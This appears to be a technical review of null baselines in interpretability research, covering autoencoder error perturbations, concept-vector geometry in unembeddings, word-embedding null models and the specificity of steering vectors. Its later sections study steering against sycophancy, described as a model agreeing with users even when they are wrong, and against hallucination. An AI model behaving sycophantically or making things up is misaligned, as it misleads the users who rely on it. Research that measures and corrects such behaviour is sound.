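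Across about two million tokens, moving along these new directions changed the predictions more than isotropic moves of the same length. At layer 6, their effect nearly matched that of the autoencoders' errors. At other layers, the new baselines were generally closer to the errors than the isotropic baseline, but the remaining gap varied considerably. Most of the anomaly disappeared with the improved null, though some may remain at particular layers.

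The reconstructions still change the model's predictions as much as they did in Gurnee's experiment, but the new comparison removes the evidence that the errors are worse than other realistic changes of the same size. This comparison may be slightly too demanding. An autoencoder learns to reproduce the axes with the most variance, so its errors are probably less concentrated along those axes than the activations are. Random directions drawn from the covariance of the errors would be a closer match.

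Earlier work had found that moving along an autoencoder's feature directions changed the model's output more than moving in isotropic directions did, and took this as a sign that the features matter to the model. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this result, but their new baseline weakened the evidence. Compared with that baseline, some autoencoders' features had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

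### Later perturbation experiments

Lee and Heimersheim found almost no difference between using real and synthetic activations, which suggests that matching the covariance was enough for their purpose, but it isn't enough for every purpose. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted synthetic vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations into three larger models. The layers just after the insertion point generally lengthened real vectors, but they shortened synthetic ones at many of the layers where they were inserted. At the best layer in each model, the change in length alone distinguished real from synthetic vectors with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. A null that replaces whole activation vectors should therefore use real ones where possible.

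*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) also builds its strictest control from real activations. Its concept directions are average differences over at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The control is built the same way, but it averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations, which have no shared concept. Such averages are approximately normal with a covariance proportional to Σ, so the control is close to a covariance-matched direction but doesn't require estimating Σ. It will have the same problem with dominant activations as covariance-matched directions. Sign-randomized directions also keep the original pairs.

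Projection variance could distort a simple comparison of effect sizes, so they instead measured how far they had to rotate activations towards each direction before a late layer responded strongly. Then they did the same for mixtures of two directions. An exponent p describes the result. Suppose each of two directions needs a push of size 1 on its own. If p = 2, an even mixture also needs a push of size 1, as it would if the model treated neither direction specially. If p = 2.3, the mixture needs about 1.05. Because each direction's own sensitivity sets the scale, sensitivity alone can't give a direction a high p.

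For concept directions, p was about 2.3 across six models from different developers. It was between 2 and 2.3 for directions from sparse autoencoders and for directions optimised to have a large effect on later layers, and about 2 for principal components and random directions. The difference corresponds to only about 5% in the size of the push, but because it recurs across models, it is better evidence that models treat concept directions specially than a large ratio to an isotropic baseline would be.

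## When does the angle between two directions mean anything?

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a right angle between two concept directions may carry no information. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models represent the hierarchy from "animal" down to "mammal" as right angles, and sets of categories as simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) replied that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

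### Whitening and concept vectors

A language model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of its final activations and that token's unembedding vector. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. Park and colleagues mainly studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2,048-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

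The model's predictions don't determine the angles between these vectors. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, every logit stays the same but the angles change. Anyone who makes a claim about angles therefore has to justify a choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues chose whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ),

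where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. This subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Suppose the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and two centred tokens are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98. Whitening moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.

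The group justifies whitening as an estimate of the "causal inner product" from its earlier work, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, are at right angles. The choice matters because the hierarchical right angles disappeared when the group centred the vectors without whitening them.

For each concept, they collected its words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. If the concept's whitened word vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ, its vector is

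ℓ = (u·μ)u, where u is Σ⁻¹μ scaled to length 1.

The words all have large and similar projections onto u, and the length of ℓ is their average projection. If the words vary equally in every direction, ℓ is their mean. Park and colleagues computed these vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

Ideally, adding the animal vector to the final activations would make all animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "eagle". From this requirement they derive that

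ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular part specific to mammals. The theory also implies that the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors, and that the vectors for mammal, bird and fish form a triangle. In Gemma-2B, the cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors were close to 0, as predicted. Results for verbs and for Llama-3-8B were similar.

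### Emotions and nonsense categories

Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on words for emotions, such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. Both sets produced right angles much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. The animal categories still formed simplices when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

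They had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. But in this framework, a sadness vector represents whether the next word is a sadness word, not a position on a scale from sad to happy. Many contexts make both joy words and sadness words more likely than "carburettor", so the framework doesn't predict opposite directions. Park's team also replied that the plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. When they estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

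The nonsense categories are a more serious problem, and overfitting explains much of it. For the animal pictures, Park and colleagues fitted each vector to all of a category's words and then plotted the same words. Suppose a category's 100 words are random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, and we use their mean as the concept vector. On a scale where the concept vector scores 1, these words will average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, because each contributed to the mean. New words from the same category will average 0. The pictures for nonsense categories therefore look convincing only because they contain no new words.

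Park and colleagues fitted each concept vector to 70% of the concept's words and scored the other 30%. The held-out words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that most WordNet concepts have a linear readout in the unembedding space, and the nonsense categories don't undermine it.

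### High dimension does not explain every right angle

Golechha and colleagues attribute the right angles to whitening and high dimension. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening would make the token vectors orthogonal, apart from a small effect of centring. Any hierarchy over those tokens, even an arbitrary one, would then satisfy Park's relations. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal, but most pairs will still be nearly orthogonal, as random directions are in high dimension.

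This argument works for only some of the predicted relations. If the vectors for animal, bird and mammal were unrelated and orthogonal, the animal vector would still be perpendicular to the difference between the other two. Observing that right angle is therefore very weak evidence that the vectors are related.

The relation between a parent vector p and a child vector c is different, because we would expect it to fail from high dimension alone. If p and c are orthogonal and have equal length, then p·(c − p) = −|p|², and the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. For p and c − p to be orthogonal, c must contain just enough of p to cancel this negative term.

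Park and colleagues agreed that their first version lacked adequate baselines, and added several. In one, they replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were far from 0, and they concluded that the orthogonality is not merely a by-product of high dimension. That conclusion is correct, but the null is weak, because a child and its real parent share words as well as a semantic relation, and choosing a random parent usually removes both.

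### Why set inclusion alone gives a right angle

Their second baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens but keeps the shared words. "Dog" might get the vector for "diamond", but every mammal word is still an animal word. The cosines between parents and child-minus-parent vectors were still close to 0, so the hierarchical right angle appeared in data with no semantic structure.

The algebra is short if we use means as concept vectors. Suppose a parent has N words and a child has n of them. After whitening and shuffling, treat the word vectors as orthogonal, each with squared length d. Their means are

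m_parent = (sum of all N vectors)/N and m_child = (sum of the child's n vectors)/n.

Only words that occur in both sums contribute to the inner product of the two means. There are n of these, and each contributes d/(nN), so

m_child · m_parent = n × d/(nN) = d/N.

The squared length of the parent's mean is N × d/N², which is also d/N. Therefore

m_parent · (m_child − m_parent) = d/N − d/N = 0.

The result holds for any subset of any set. For example, {dog, sandwich, running} can be a child of {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}.

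The same algebra weakens one of the paper's other results. Park and colleagues added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the final activations. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. At the final layer, however, the change in log-odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so it measures the same geometry again. The concept vectors had also been fitted to all the words. Because mammals and reptiles are both subsets of the animals, their average projections onto the animal vector would be equal even if the vectors were shuffled.

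### What happens when the words are split

To remove the effect of set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each concept vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so some of the words used for "mammal" were not used for "animal".

| Comparison | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real concepts | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Random concept as parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
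| Shuffled unembeddings | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |

The shuffled baseline moves to about −0.2 because the parent's mean now averages only 0.7N words, which raises its squared length to d/(0.7N). The inner product of the two means is still d/N on average, because each of the child's words has a 49% chance of being in both samples and the means now divide by 0.7n and 0.7N. Subtracting the squared length from the inner product therefore gives a negative number. Dividing by the lengths gives a cosine of −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Set inclusion therefore explains the shuffled baseline in both versions of the test.

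The directions for the real concepts remained orthogonal, and Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects semantic structure. It must reflect some semantic structure, because shuffling removes it. But shuffling destroys both the similarity between words in the same category and the arrangement of categories into a hierarchy, and the similarity alone may be enough to explain the result.

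Suppose we merge three real but unrelated categories, such as mammals, tools and countries, into a made-up parent. Suppose also that they have equal numbers of words and that their mean vectors are perpendicular, each with length L. The parent's mean is one third of their sum, so its squared length is 3L²/9 = L²/3. Its inner product with the mammal mean is also L²/3, so the parent's mean is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal mean and itself. If a category's mean changes little from one sample of words to another, as the held-out scores suggest, the two vectors will remain perpendicular after the split, and the meaningless parent will pass the test.

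More generally, when children divide up all of a parent's words, the parent's mean is the average of the children's means, weighted by size, so the weighted average of the child-minus-parent differences along the parent must be zero. Only individual children's deviations from zero can be informative. A better null would keep real categories intact, assign them to random parents, and recompute each parent's vector from its new words.

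The similarity between siblings is better evidence of a hierarchy than the similarity between parent and child. If mammal and bird both contain the animal vector, their cosine should be clearly positive. Park and colleagues found that cosines between concepts followed distances in WordNet. After shuffling, children still resembled their parents, as expected from set inclusion, but siblings were nearly orthogonal. High dimension can't explain the similarity between real siblings, because it pushes cosines towards 0, and neither can set inclusion, unless the siblings have many words in common.

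### Do the simplices survive?

Finding that the vectors for a set of categories form a simplex doesn't support the theory, because almost any set of vectors would form one. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and three random points in 2,048 dimensions essentially never do. Larger sets of random points also almost always form simplices, as long as they have at most 2,049 members.

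Park's team replied that its contribution was to give concept vectors a length, which makes it possible to define these shapes. The theory also makes the falsifiable prediction that each category's words will gather at its corner of the simplex. They did so in the plots, with some scatter, but the plots included the words used for fitting. The test on held-out words is sounder, and it supports the individual concept vectors but provides no further evidence about simplices.

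### A rival explanation from word counts

Even a real hierarchy in the vectors doesn't establish Park's explanation, that concept vectors should change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler explanation. Words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They built artificial word vectors from that curve alone and repeated the test with 70% samples. For both the artificial vectors and Gemma's, the cosines were near 0 with real parents and clearly different with random parents.

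The artificial vectors don't come from a language model, so the right angles can't be evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The angles may still be useful to the model. Nava and Wyart find that they are only approximately right angles, even in the noise-free version.

They also test a more detailed prediction. In a small hierarchy of organisms, the second principal component should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Their stricter null shuffles the word vectors in each hierarchy among its positions. This preserves all the angles and lengths in the set and changes only which vector is assigned to which position. Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the predicted pattern better than this null did. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama also matched it better than the null, but much less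 closely than the unembedding vectors.

The dispute is therefore mostly about a model's output vocabulary. Park and colleagues say that their whitening step works only at the final layer, and they leave the geometry of internal layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method applies only to concepts whose words are single tokens, which excludes examples such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player.

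### Null models for a whole cloud of vectors

Researchers also make claims about the shape of a whole set of word vectors, for example that it has few dimensions or resembles a tree. *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, December 2026) measures such properties in 300-dimensional GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings, two older kinds of static word vectors. It compares the results with the same measurements on three artificial point clouds and on embeddings retrained on shuffled text.

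| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic: standard normal vectors | Number of vectors and dimensions | All other structure |
| Covariance-matched: normal vectors with the real mean and covariance | How much the cloud varies along each axis | Clusters and other structure beyond the covariance |
| Coordinate-permuted: each coordinate's values shuffled among the words | The distribution of each coordinate | All relations between coordinates |
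| Retraining on shuffled text | Word frequencies and training method | Which words occur together |

Nearly every measurement on both embeddings differed from the isotropic null, so Quigley relies mainly on the covariance-matched null. The two nulls would be the same in Park's whitened space, because whitening makes the variance equal in every direction. So the random unembedding vectors that Golechha and colleagues used were a stricter control in that space than isotropic vectors usually are.

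Quigley scaled the word vectors to length 1 and estimated their local dimension from the distances between each word and its 20 nearest neighbours. These distances are more alike in a space with more dimensions. The estimate was 26 for GloVe and 27 for Word2Vec, compared with 61 and 71 for their covariance-matched nulls. This gap shows structure beyond the covariance. But an estimate of 26 doesn't mean that the words lie on a 26-dimensional surface, because the estimator gives far too low a number for the null clouds, which fill all 300 dimensions.

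### Retraining on shuffled text

To find out whether that structure comes from the text, Quigley trained GloVe and skip-gram (one of the training methods behind Word2Vec) on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia. Quigley then shuffled the tokens within blocks of 100 million and retrained both on three shuffled copies. The table gives the difference between each embedding and its own covariance-matched null, averaged over the copies for the shuffled text:

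| Measurement | Original text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, skip-gram | −33.8 | −4.6 |
| Local dimension, GloVe | −21.6 | +4.0 |
| Curvature, skip-gram | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Curvature, GloVe | +0.043 | −0.037 |

Shuffling the text reduced skip-gram's deficit in local dimension to 13% of its original size and eliminated GloVe's. The low local dimension therefore depends mostly on which words occur together. A measure of dimension that uses distances across much more of the cloud was also below its null, but shuffling didn't reduce that deficit for either method.

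Ollivier–Ricci curvature is higher when neighbouring words have overlapping sets of neighbours. Shuffling the text left 91% of skip-gram's excess over the covariance-matched null in place, so the excess alone is not good evidence of meaningful structure. The original and shuffled embeddings reach similar values in different ways. With shuffled text, a few words become neighbours of many others. The highest count averaged about 900 across the shuffled copies, compared with 74 for the original text. The overlap in the original must therefore have some other source, which Quigley leaves undetermined. GloVe's excess disappeared after shuffling, but its shuffled vectors collapsed onto a few directions, so Quigley treats the comparison only as a bound on how much the text contributes.

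Gromov hyperbolicity, the measurement most relevant to hierarchies, is often used to assess how tree-like a set of points is. We take four points, pair them up in the three possible ways, and add the two distances in each pairing. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. δ is half the largest gap between these two sums over many sets of four points, and a low ratio of δ to the diameter of the whole point cloud suggests a tree. The ratios were low for GloVe (0.095) and Word2Vec (0.086), but both were within two standard deviations of their covariance-matched nulls (0.107 and 0.100).

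When the vectors were not scaled to length 1, GloVe's ratio fell to 0.047, more than five standard deviations below its null. On the Wikipedia embeddings, shuffling the text reproduced all of the corresponding effect for both methods. Word frequencies and vector lengths are enough to produce it, so a ratio can fall far below the covariance-matched null, and suggest a tree-like embedding, without having anything to do with meaning.

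Quigley's large gaps are more reliable than the small ones. Each null for a full embedding has only ten draws, and two samples of words from the same embedding differed by about three null standard deviations on some measurements. Quigley therefore treats any gap within about seven standard deviations as provisional. The dimension deficits of the released embeddings are far larger, at 118 and 125 standard deviations. The evidence about the source of these deficits is weaker, because it comes from one corpus, one original model per method and three shuffles.

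## Is a steering effect specific to the direction?

Suppose a researcher adds a "sentiment" direction to a model's activations and the model writes more positive reviews. Almost any large enough change to the activations alters the output. If random directions have a smaller effect, the effect depends on which direction the researcher chose. To attribute the effect to sentiment, the researcher also has to show that directions for other concepts don't have the same effect.

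*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports results from steering two models with function vectors, which come from examples of a task and make a model carry it out. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalized scale, while four comparison directions of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector scored 0.544, which was higher than a random direction (0.175) but lower than three structured comparison directions (0.612 to 0.665). Comparing the target vector with only the random direction would have made its effect look specific to the task.

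Random directions can also have effects. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a learned direction switched models between Chinese and English much more reliably than random directions of the same length. However, random directions pushed some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. The paper recommends judging a steering effect against the model's background sensitivity to disturbance, instead of assuming that random directions have no effect.

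### Equal length is not equal dose

Most papers scale random directions to the length of the steering vector, but models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, a LessWrong post, tests difference-in-means directions for language, programming language and gender in three models. Random directions needed much larger magnitudes to produce a comparable response. A random direction of equal length may therefore fail to reproduce the steering effect only because it barely disturbs the model.

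*SteerCheck* instead gives every direction the same effect on unrelated prompts. It measures this effect by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. Call this divergence κ, and suppose we add c·v to the activations. When c is 0, κ is 0, which is its minimum, so its slope there is also 0 and it grows with the square of c:

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions respond to a small push in each direction. A behaviour score s changes in proportion to c itself:

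Δs ≈ c(v·∇s),

where ∇s is the gradient of s, which points the way s rises fastest. Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s)/√(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, directions can differ only in the last ratio, which is the change in behaviour per unit of general disruption.

For example, suppose vᵀFv is 0.02 and v·∇s is 1 for a learned direction, while for a random direction they are 0.0002 and 0.05. If both pushes have length 3, the behaviour score rises by 3 for the learned direction and 0.15 for the random one, a ratio of 20. But κ is 0.09 for the learned direction and only 0.0009 for the random one. The random push needs a length of 30 to reach a κ of 0.09, and at that length it raises the score by 1.5, so the learned direction is only twice as effective at equal κ.

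These formulas hold only for small pushes, so *SteerCheck* sets the dose by measurement. For each direction, it searches for the c that gives a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on a set of neutral prompts. The search never uses the behaviour score.

That precaution matters because even a random direction can steer effectively when its coefficient is tuned. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed coefficient with coefficients that depend on the context. Random directions and single neurons rarely steered successfully with a fixed coefficient, but they could with context-dependent ones. If a researcher tunes the learned direction's coefficient on the target behaviour but uses a standard coefficient for the controls, some of the learned direction's advantage may come from the tuning.

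### One steering vector against three kinds of null direction

The main experiment in *SteerCheck*, published in August 2026, tested one difference-in-means direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The direction was meant to counteract sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. On 128 test items, steering raised the logit of the desired answer relative to its alternative by 4.23 on average.

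The researchers compared this effect with the effects of 320 directions from each of three families, all with matched KL divergence: isotropic directions, random directions within the top eight principal components, and sign-randomized directions. They set the threshold at 0.01 in advance and used Holm's method to adjust for testing three families. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. An initial screen with 100 draws per family couldn't have met the threshold, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

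| Null directions | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the real effect | Adjusted p | SD of cosine with the real direction | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 | 0.01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The real direction passed against the first two families but narrowly failed against the sign-randomized directions. Four of the sign-randomized draws had effects above the real one. If only two had, the adjusted p would have been 0.00935.

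The isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the real effect. A random direction and its reverse are equally likely, so if reversing a direction reversed its effect, the average would be close to zero. Disturbing this model therefore tends to raise the anti-sycophancy score regardless of direction, possibly because the unsteered model strongly prefers the sycophantic answer on some items and any disturbance weakens that preference. A researcher who compared steering only with the unsteered model would attribute this part of the effect to the direction too.

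The researchers also required that steering not backfire on the worst-affected items, which they measured by the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects. That effect was −1.5, no better than the null directions achieved in any of the three families (adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97), so the overall result was negative. But they had not measured how often this part of the test detects a real effect, and they describe the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that it is absent.

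### Why sign-randomized directions stay aligned

After seeing these results, the researchers used the saved random seed to regenerate all 960 null directions and measured their cosines with the real direction. A quarter of the sign-randomized directions had cosines above 0.5, and about one in twenty were above 0.9. The four that beat the real direction were similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

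This may seem odd, because random sign flips should cancel whatever the contrast pairs have in common. They do cancel most of it, but they cancel everything else as well. Let dᵢ be the difference in activations between the two members of pair i, let u be the real direction, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of dᵢ that lies along u. A sign-randomized direction is

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ,

scaled to length 1, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Before scaling:

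- its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ, which has mean 0 and standard deviation rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs;
- its length is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n.

The cosine is the component divided by the length. The factor √n cancels, so

SD of the cosine ≈ A = rms(pᵢ)/rms(|dᵢ|).

Suppose every pair's difference has length 10 and a component of 6 along u, the direction that the pairs share. With 100 pairs, the component of v along u has a standard deviation of 0.6, and v has a length of about 1. With 10,000 pairs, these shrink to 0.06 and 0.1. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so using more pairs doesn't help. The ratio depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along u.

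For the direction in the main experiment, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. The researchers also simulated sign-randomized directions for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 and had a correlation of 0.979 with A. All 21 combinations use models from two related Qwen series, so the relationship may differ in other models. A is easy to report because computing it requires only the stored activations from the contrast pairs.

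### How the effect depends on the cosine

The 960 null directions also show how the effect changes with the cosine at a fixed KL divergence. The table groups directions from all three families by their cosine with the real one:

| Average cosine with the real direction | Effect, as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
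| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The sign of the effect depends on the direction. Directions with a negative cosine to the learned direction lower the score, and its exact reverse changes the score by −3.90, so the effect is not just a response to disturbance. But raising the cosine from 0 to 0.3 adds 44 percentage points, while raising it from 0.3 to 1 adds only 27. Isotropic directions all have cosines near 0, so beating them is weak evidence that the learned direction does better than one at, say, 70 degrees to it.

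The researchers found a similar curve when they built directions with known cosines with the gradient of the behaviour score. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27. The real steering vector had a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient.

These results come from one behaviour, one layer and one model, and the families pooled in the table differ in more than their cosines. *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) suggests that cosines predict steering effects much less well across different behaviours. It measured, in four models, how steering one of seven behaviours changed the other six. The rank correlation between this change and the cosine of the two behaviours' directions was 0.29, compared with 0.94 between effect and cosine among *SteerCheck*'s sign-randomized directions.

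### A narrower test, but still a valid one

A p-value from sign-randomized directions is valid if it is arbitrary which member of each pair counts as positive. The ranking argument behind it then holds even when some of the null directions closely resemble the real one.

The alignment reduces the test's power to detect a real effect. In the extreme case, all the pair differences are parallel and A is 1, so every sign-randomized direction is either the real direction or its exact reverse. About half the null draws then tie with the real effect, and p is about 0.5 however well the vector works. Very consistent contrast pairs could therefore cause a real effect to fail this test.

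For Qwen3-14B, the experiment did not establish, at the 0.01 level, that the vector outperforms a set of directions that includes many near-copies of it. This is only weak evidence against the vector. A pass would have been stronger evidence, although it would still have depended on the assumption that the two members of each pair are interchangeable. In these pairs, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Randomly flipping the signs destroys the link to these words as well as the link to sycophancy, so a pass couldn't have distinguished an anti-sycophancy direction from a direction for "No".

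### Vectors that pass the test

A negative result means little if no vector could pass the test, so *SteerCheck* includes a second study of vectors expected to do better. It tested a direction for continuing English text in French and another for detoxifying text, each in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With 512 test items and 999 draws per family, the French direction passed every part of the test in both models, including the requirement on the worst-affected items. The detoxifying direction passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

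The French direction's contrast pairs were very consistent, so by the argument above it should have had difficulty outperforming sign-randomized directions. It probably passed because this study reversed exactly eight pairs in each block of 16 instead of flipping a coin for each pair. If every pair has the same component along the real direction, eight positive and eight negative signs cancel those components exactly, so any remaining alignment must come from variation between pairs.

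The usual ranking argument guarantees the p-value only if the null could have drawn the real pattern of signs. Balancing the signs removes that guarantee, because the real direction uses a positive sign for every pair and a balanced draw never does. In addition, none of the three passes survived when the researchers allowed for a slight departure from the assumed randomization, by a factor of 1.10. The French result in Qwen is still convincing, because the average effect was 12.5 and the effect on the worst-affected items was 7.2. The other two passes had much smaller margins.

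### Correcting the user or contradicting the user?

If a vector makes a model more truthful, it should help with new questions and shouldn't make the model contradict users who are right. *SteerCheck* tested both predictions with new directions built from FEVER, a collection of true and false claims. On 1,024 new items, steering increased Qwen's average preference for the correct answer by 0.37 logits but didn't significantly improve its accuracy. DeepSeek passed neither test. In Gemma-3-27B, that preference fell slightly.

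The researchers then wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right. They scored each model in two ways, by its preference between complete answers and by the probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations. Steering raised the score for wrong users in all four combinations of model and scoring method, so a paper that tested only those users would have reported four successes. But in three of the four, steering lowered the score for correct users, as we would expect if the vector makes the model disagree with people in general. The exception was Qwen's preference between complete answers, and even there its accuracy with wrong users fell slightly, from 79.7% to 78.1%.

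When people rated free-form answers, steering raised DeepSeek's share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points for users who were wrong, with no detectable loss for users who were right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points. DeepSeek had failed with correct users on both automatic scores, so the choice of outcome measure can reverse the conclusion about the same vector.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning errors. It tests steering on types of rule that the model already handles correctly. Steering that repairs the model's reasoning should leave those answers unchanged, while steering that pushes the model towards a particular label will change them. The paper reports that steering often imposed a label instead of repairing the reasoning.

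The intervention may also change the model's answer without involving the concept. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace for "arithmetic truth" in three language models that checked sums. Intervening on the subspace could turn wrong judgements into right ones. But on held-out examples, a probe trained to predict the true answer from the subspace performed at chance, while a probe trained to predict the model's own answer was always right. The subspace therefore encoded which answer the model was about to give. Intervening on random subspaces would probably not have changed the answers, so comparing against them would not have shown that the name "arithmetic truth" was wrong.

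Reversing the vector is a check that takes less compute. *How Far Can You Steer?* had a language model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for sycophancy and for hallucination (making things up). The average sycophancy scores were in the expected order: 1.35 when steering against sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it. For hallucination, the average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so both directions apparently just disturbed the model. The hallucination vectors had mostly worked as intended on multiple-choice questions, so a specificity result from one kind of test may not apply to another.

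### Why did another study find that shuffled directions fail?

*How Far Can You Steer?* reports much clearer results against null directions than *SteerCheck* does. It tested each of its 109 steering settings against three sets of 20 null directions: isotropic directions of equal length, isotropic directions with matched KL divergence, and sign-randomized directions, which it calls label-shuffled. The average effect of each kind of null direction was close to zero.

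As with the average AUROC of random probes, the average for sign-randomized directions carries almost no information, because each direction is as likely as its reverse. It is more useful to count how often the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its null effects:

| Null directions | Settings where the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | 96% |
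| Isotropic, matched KL divergence | 84% |
| Sign-randomized, equal length | 72.5% |

By this measure, sign-randomized directions were the strictest control, as they were in *SteerCheck*, although *How Far Can You Steer?* describes the KL-matched control as stronger. In Llama 3.1, the real vector passed against sign-randomized directions in only 53% of settings. The first two rows use the same kind of random direction and differ only in dose, so some of the equal-length directions probably failed because their dose was too small.

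The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *SteerCheck*, the real effect was larger than 316 of the 320 sign-randomized effects, putting it above the 97.5th percentile. It would have passed by the standard of *How Far Can You Steer?*, but it failed because *SteerCheck* used a threshold of 0.01 and enough draws to apply it. If 4 in 320 null directions have a larger effect than the real one, the chance that none of 20 draws does is (316/320)²⁰, or 78%. Vectors no better than the one in *SteerCheck* would therefore pass about as often as those in *How Far Can You Steer?* did.

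With only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values, so the study treats these percentages as descriptive rather than as significance tests.

Another likely reason for the difference is that *How Far Can You Steer?* scaled its sign-randomized directions to equal length, whereas *SteerCheck* matched directions by KL divergence. Matching KL gives a partly aligned direction a larger coefficient if the model is less sensitive to it, which brings its effect closer to that of the real direction. Sign-randomized directions with matched KL would have been a stricter control than any of the three in the table.

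### Steering vectors that don't match the concept's features

Comparing effects on behaviour can't establish what a vector represents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla compares steering vectors with concept features found by sparse autoencoders, a procedure he calls Structural Specificity Testing. If a vector encodes a concept, its decomposition into an autoencoder's features should include the feature for that concept more often than chance would predict.

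The study covers 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after a Bonferroni correction. Steering vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from analytical methods overlapped with some features, mostly those for formatting and syntax.

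The study is unlikely to have missed a strong match through lack of data, since 0.4% of 950 concepts is about four. If the autoencoder had, say, 16,000 features, 20 chosen at random would include the right one for about one concept. The results are good evidence that a steering vector can work without resembling the feature labeled with the concept.

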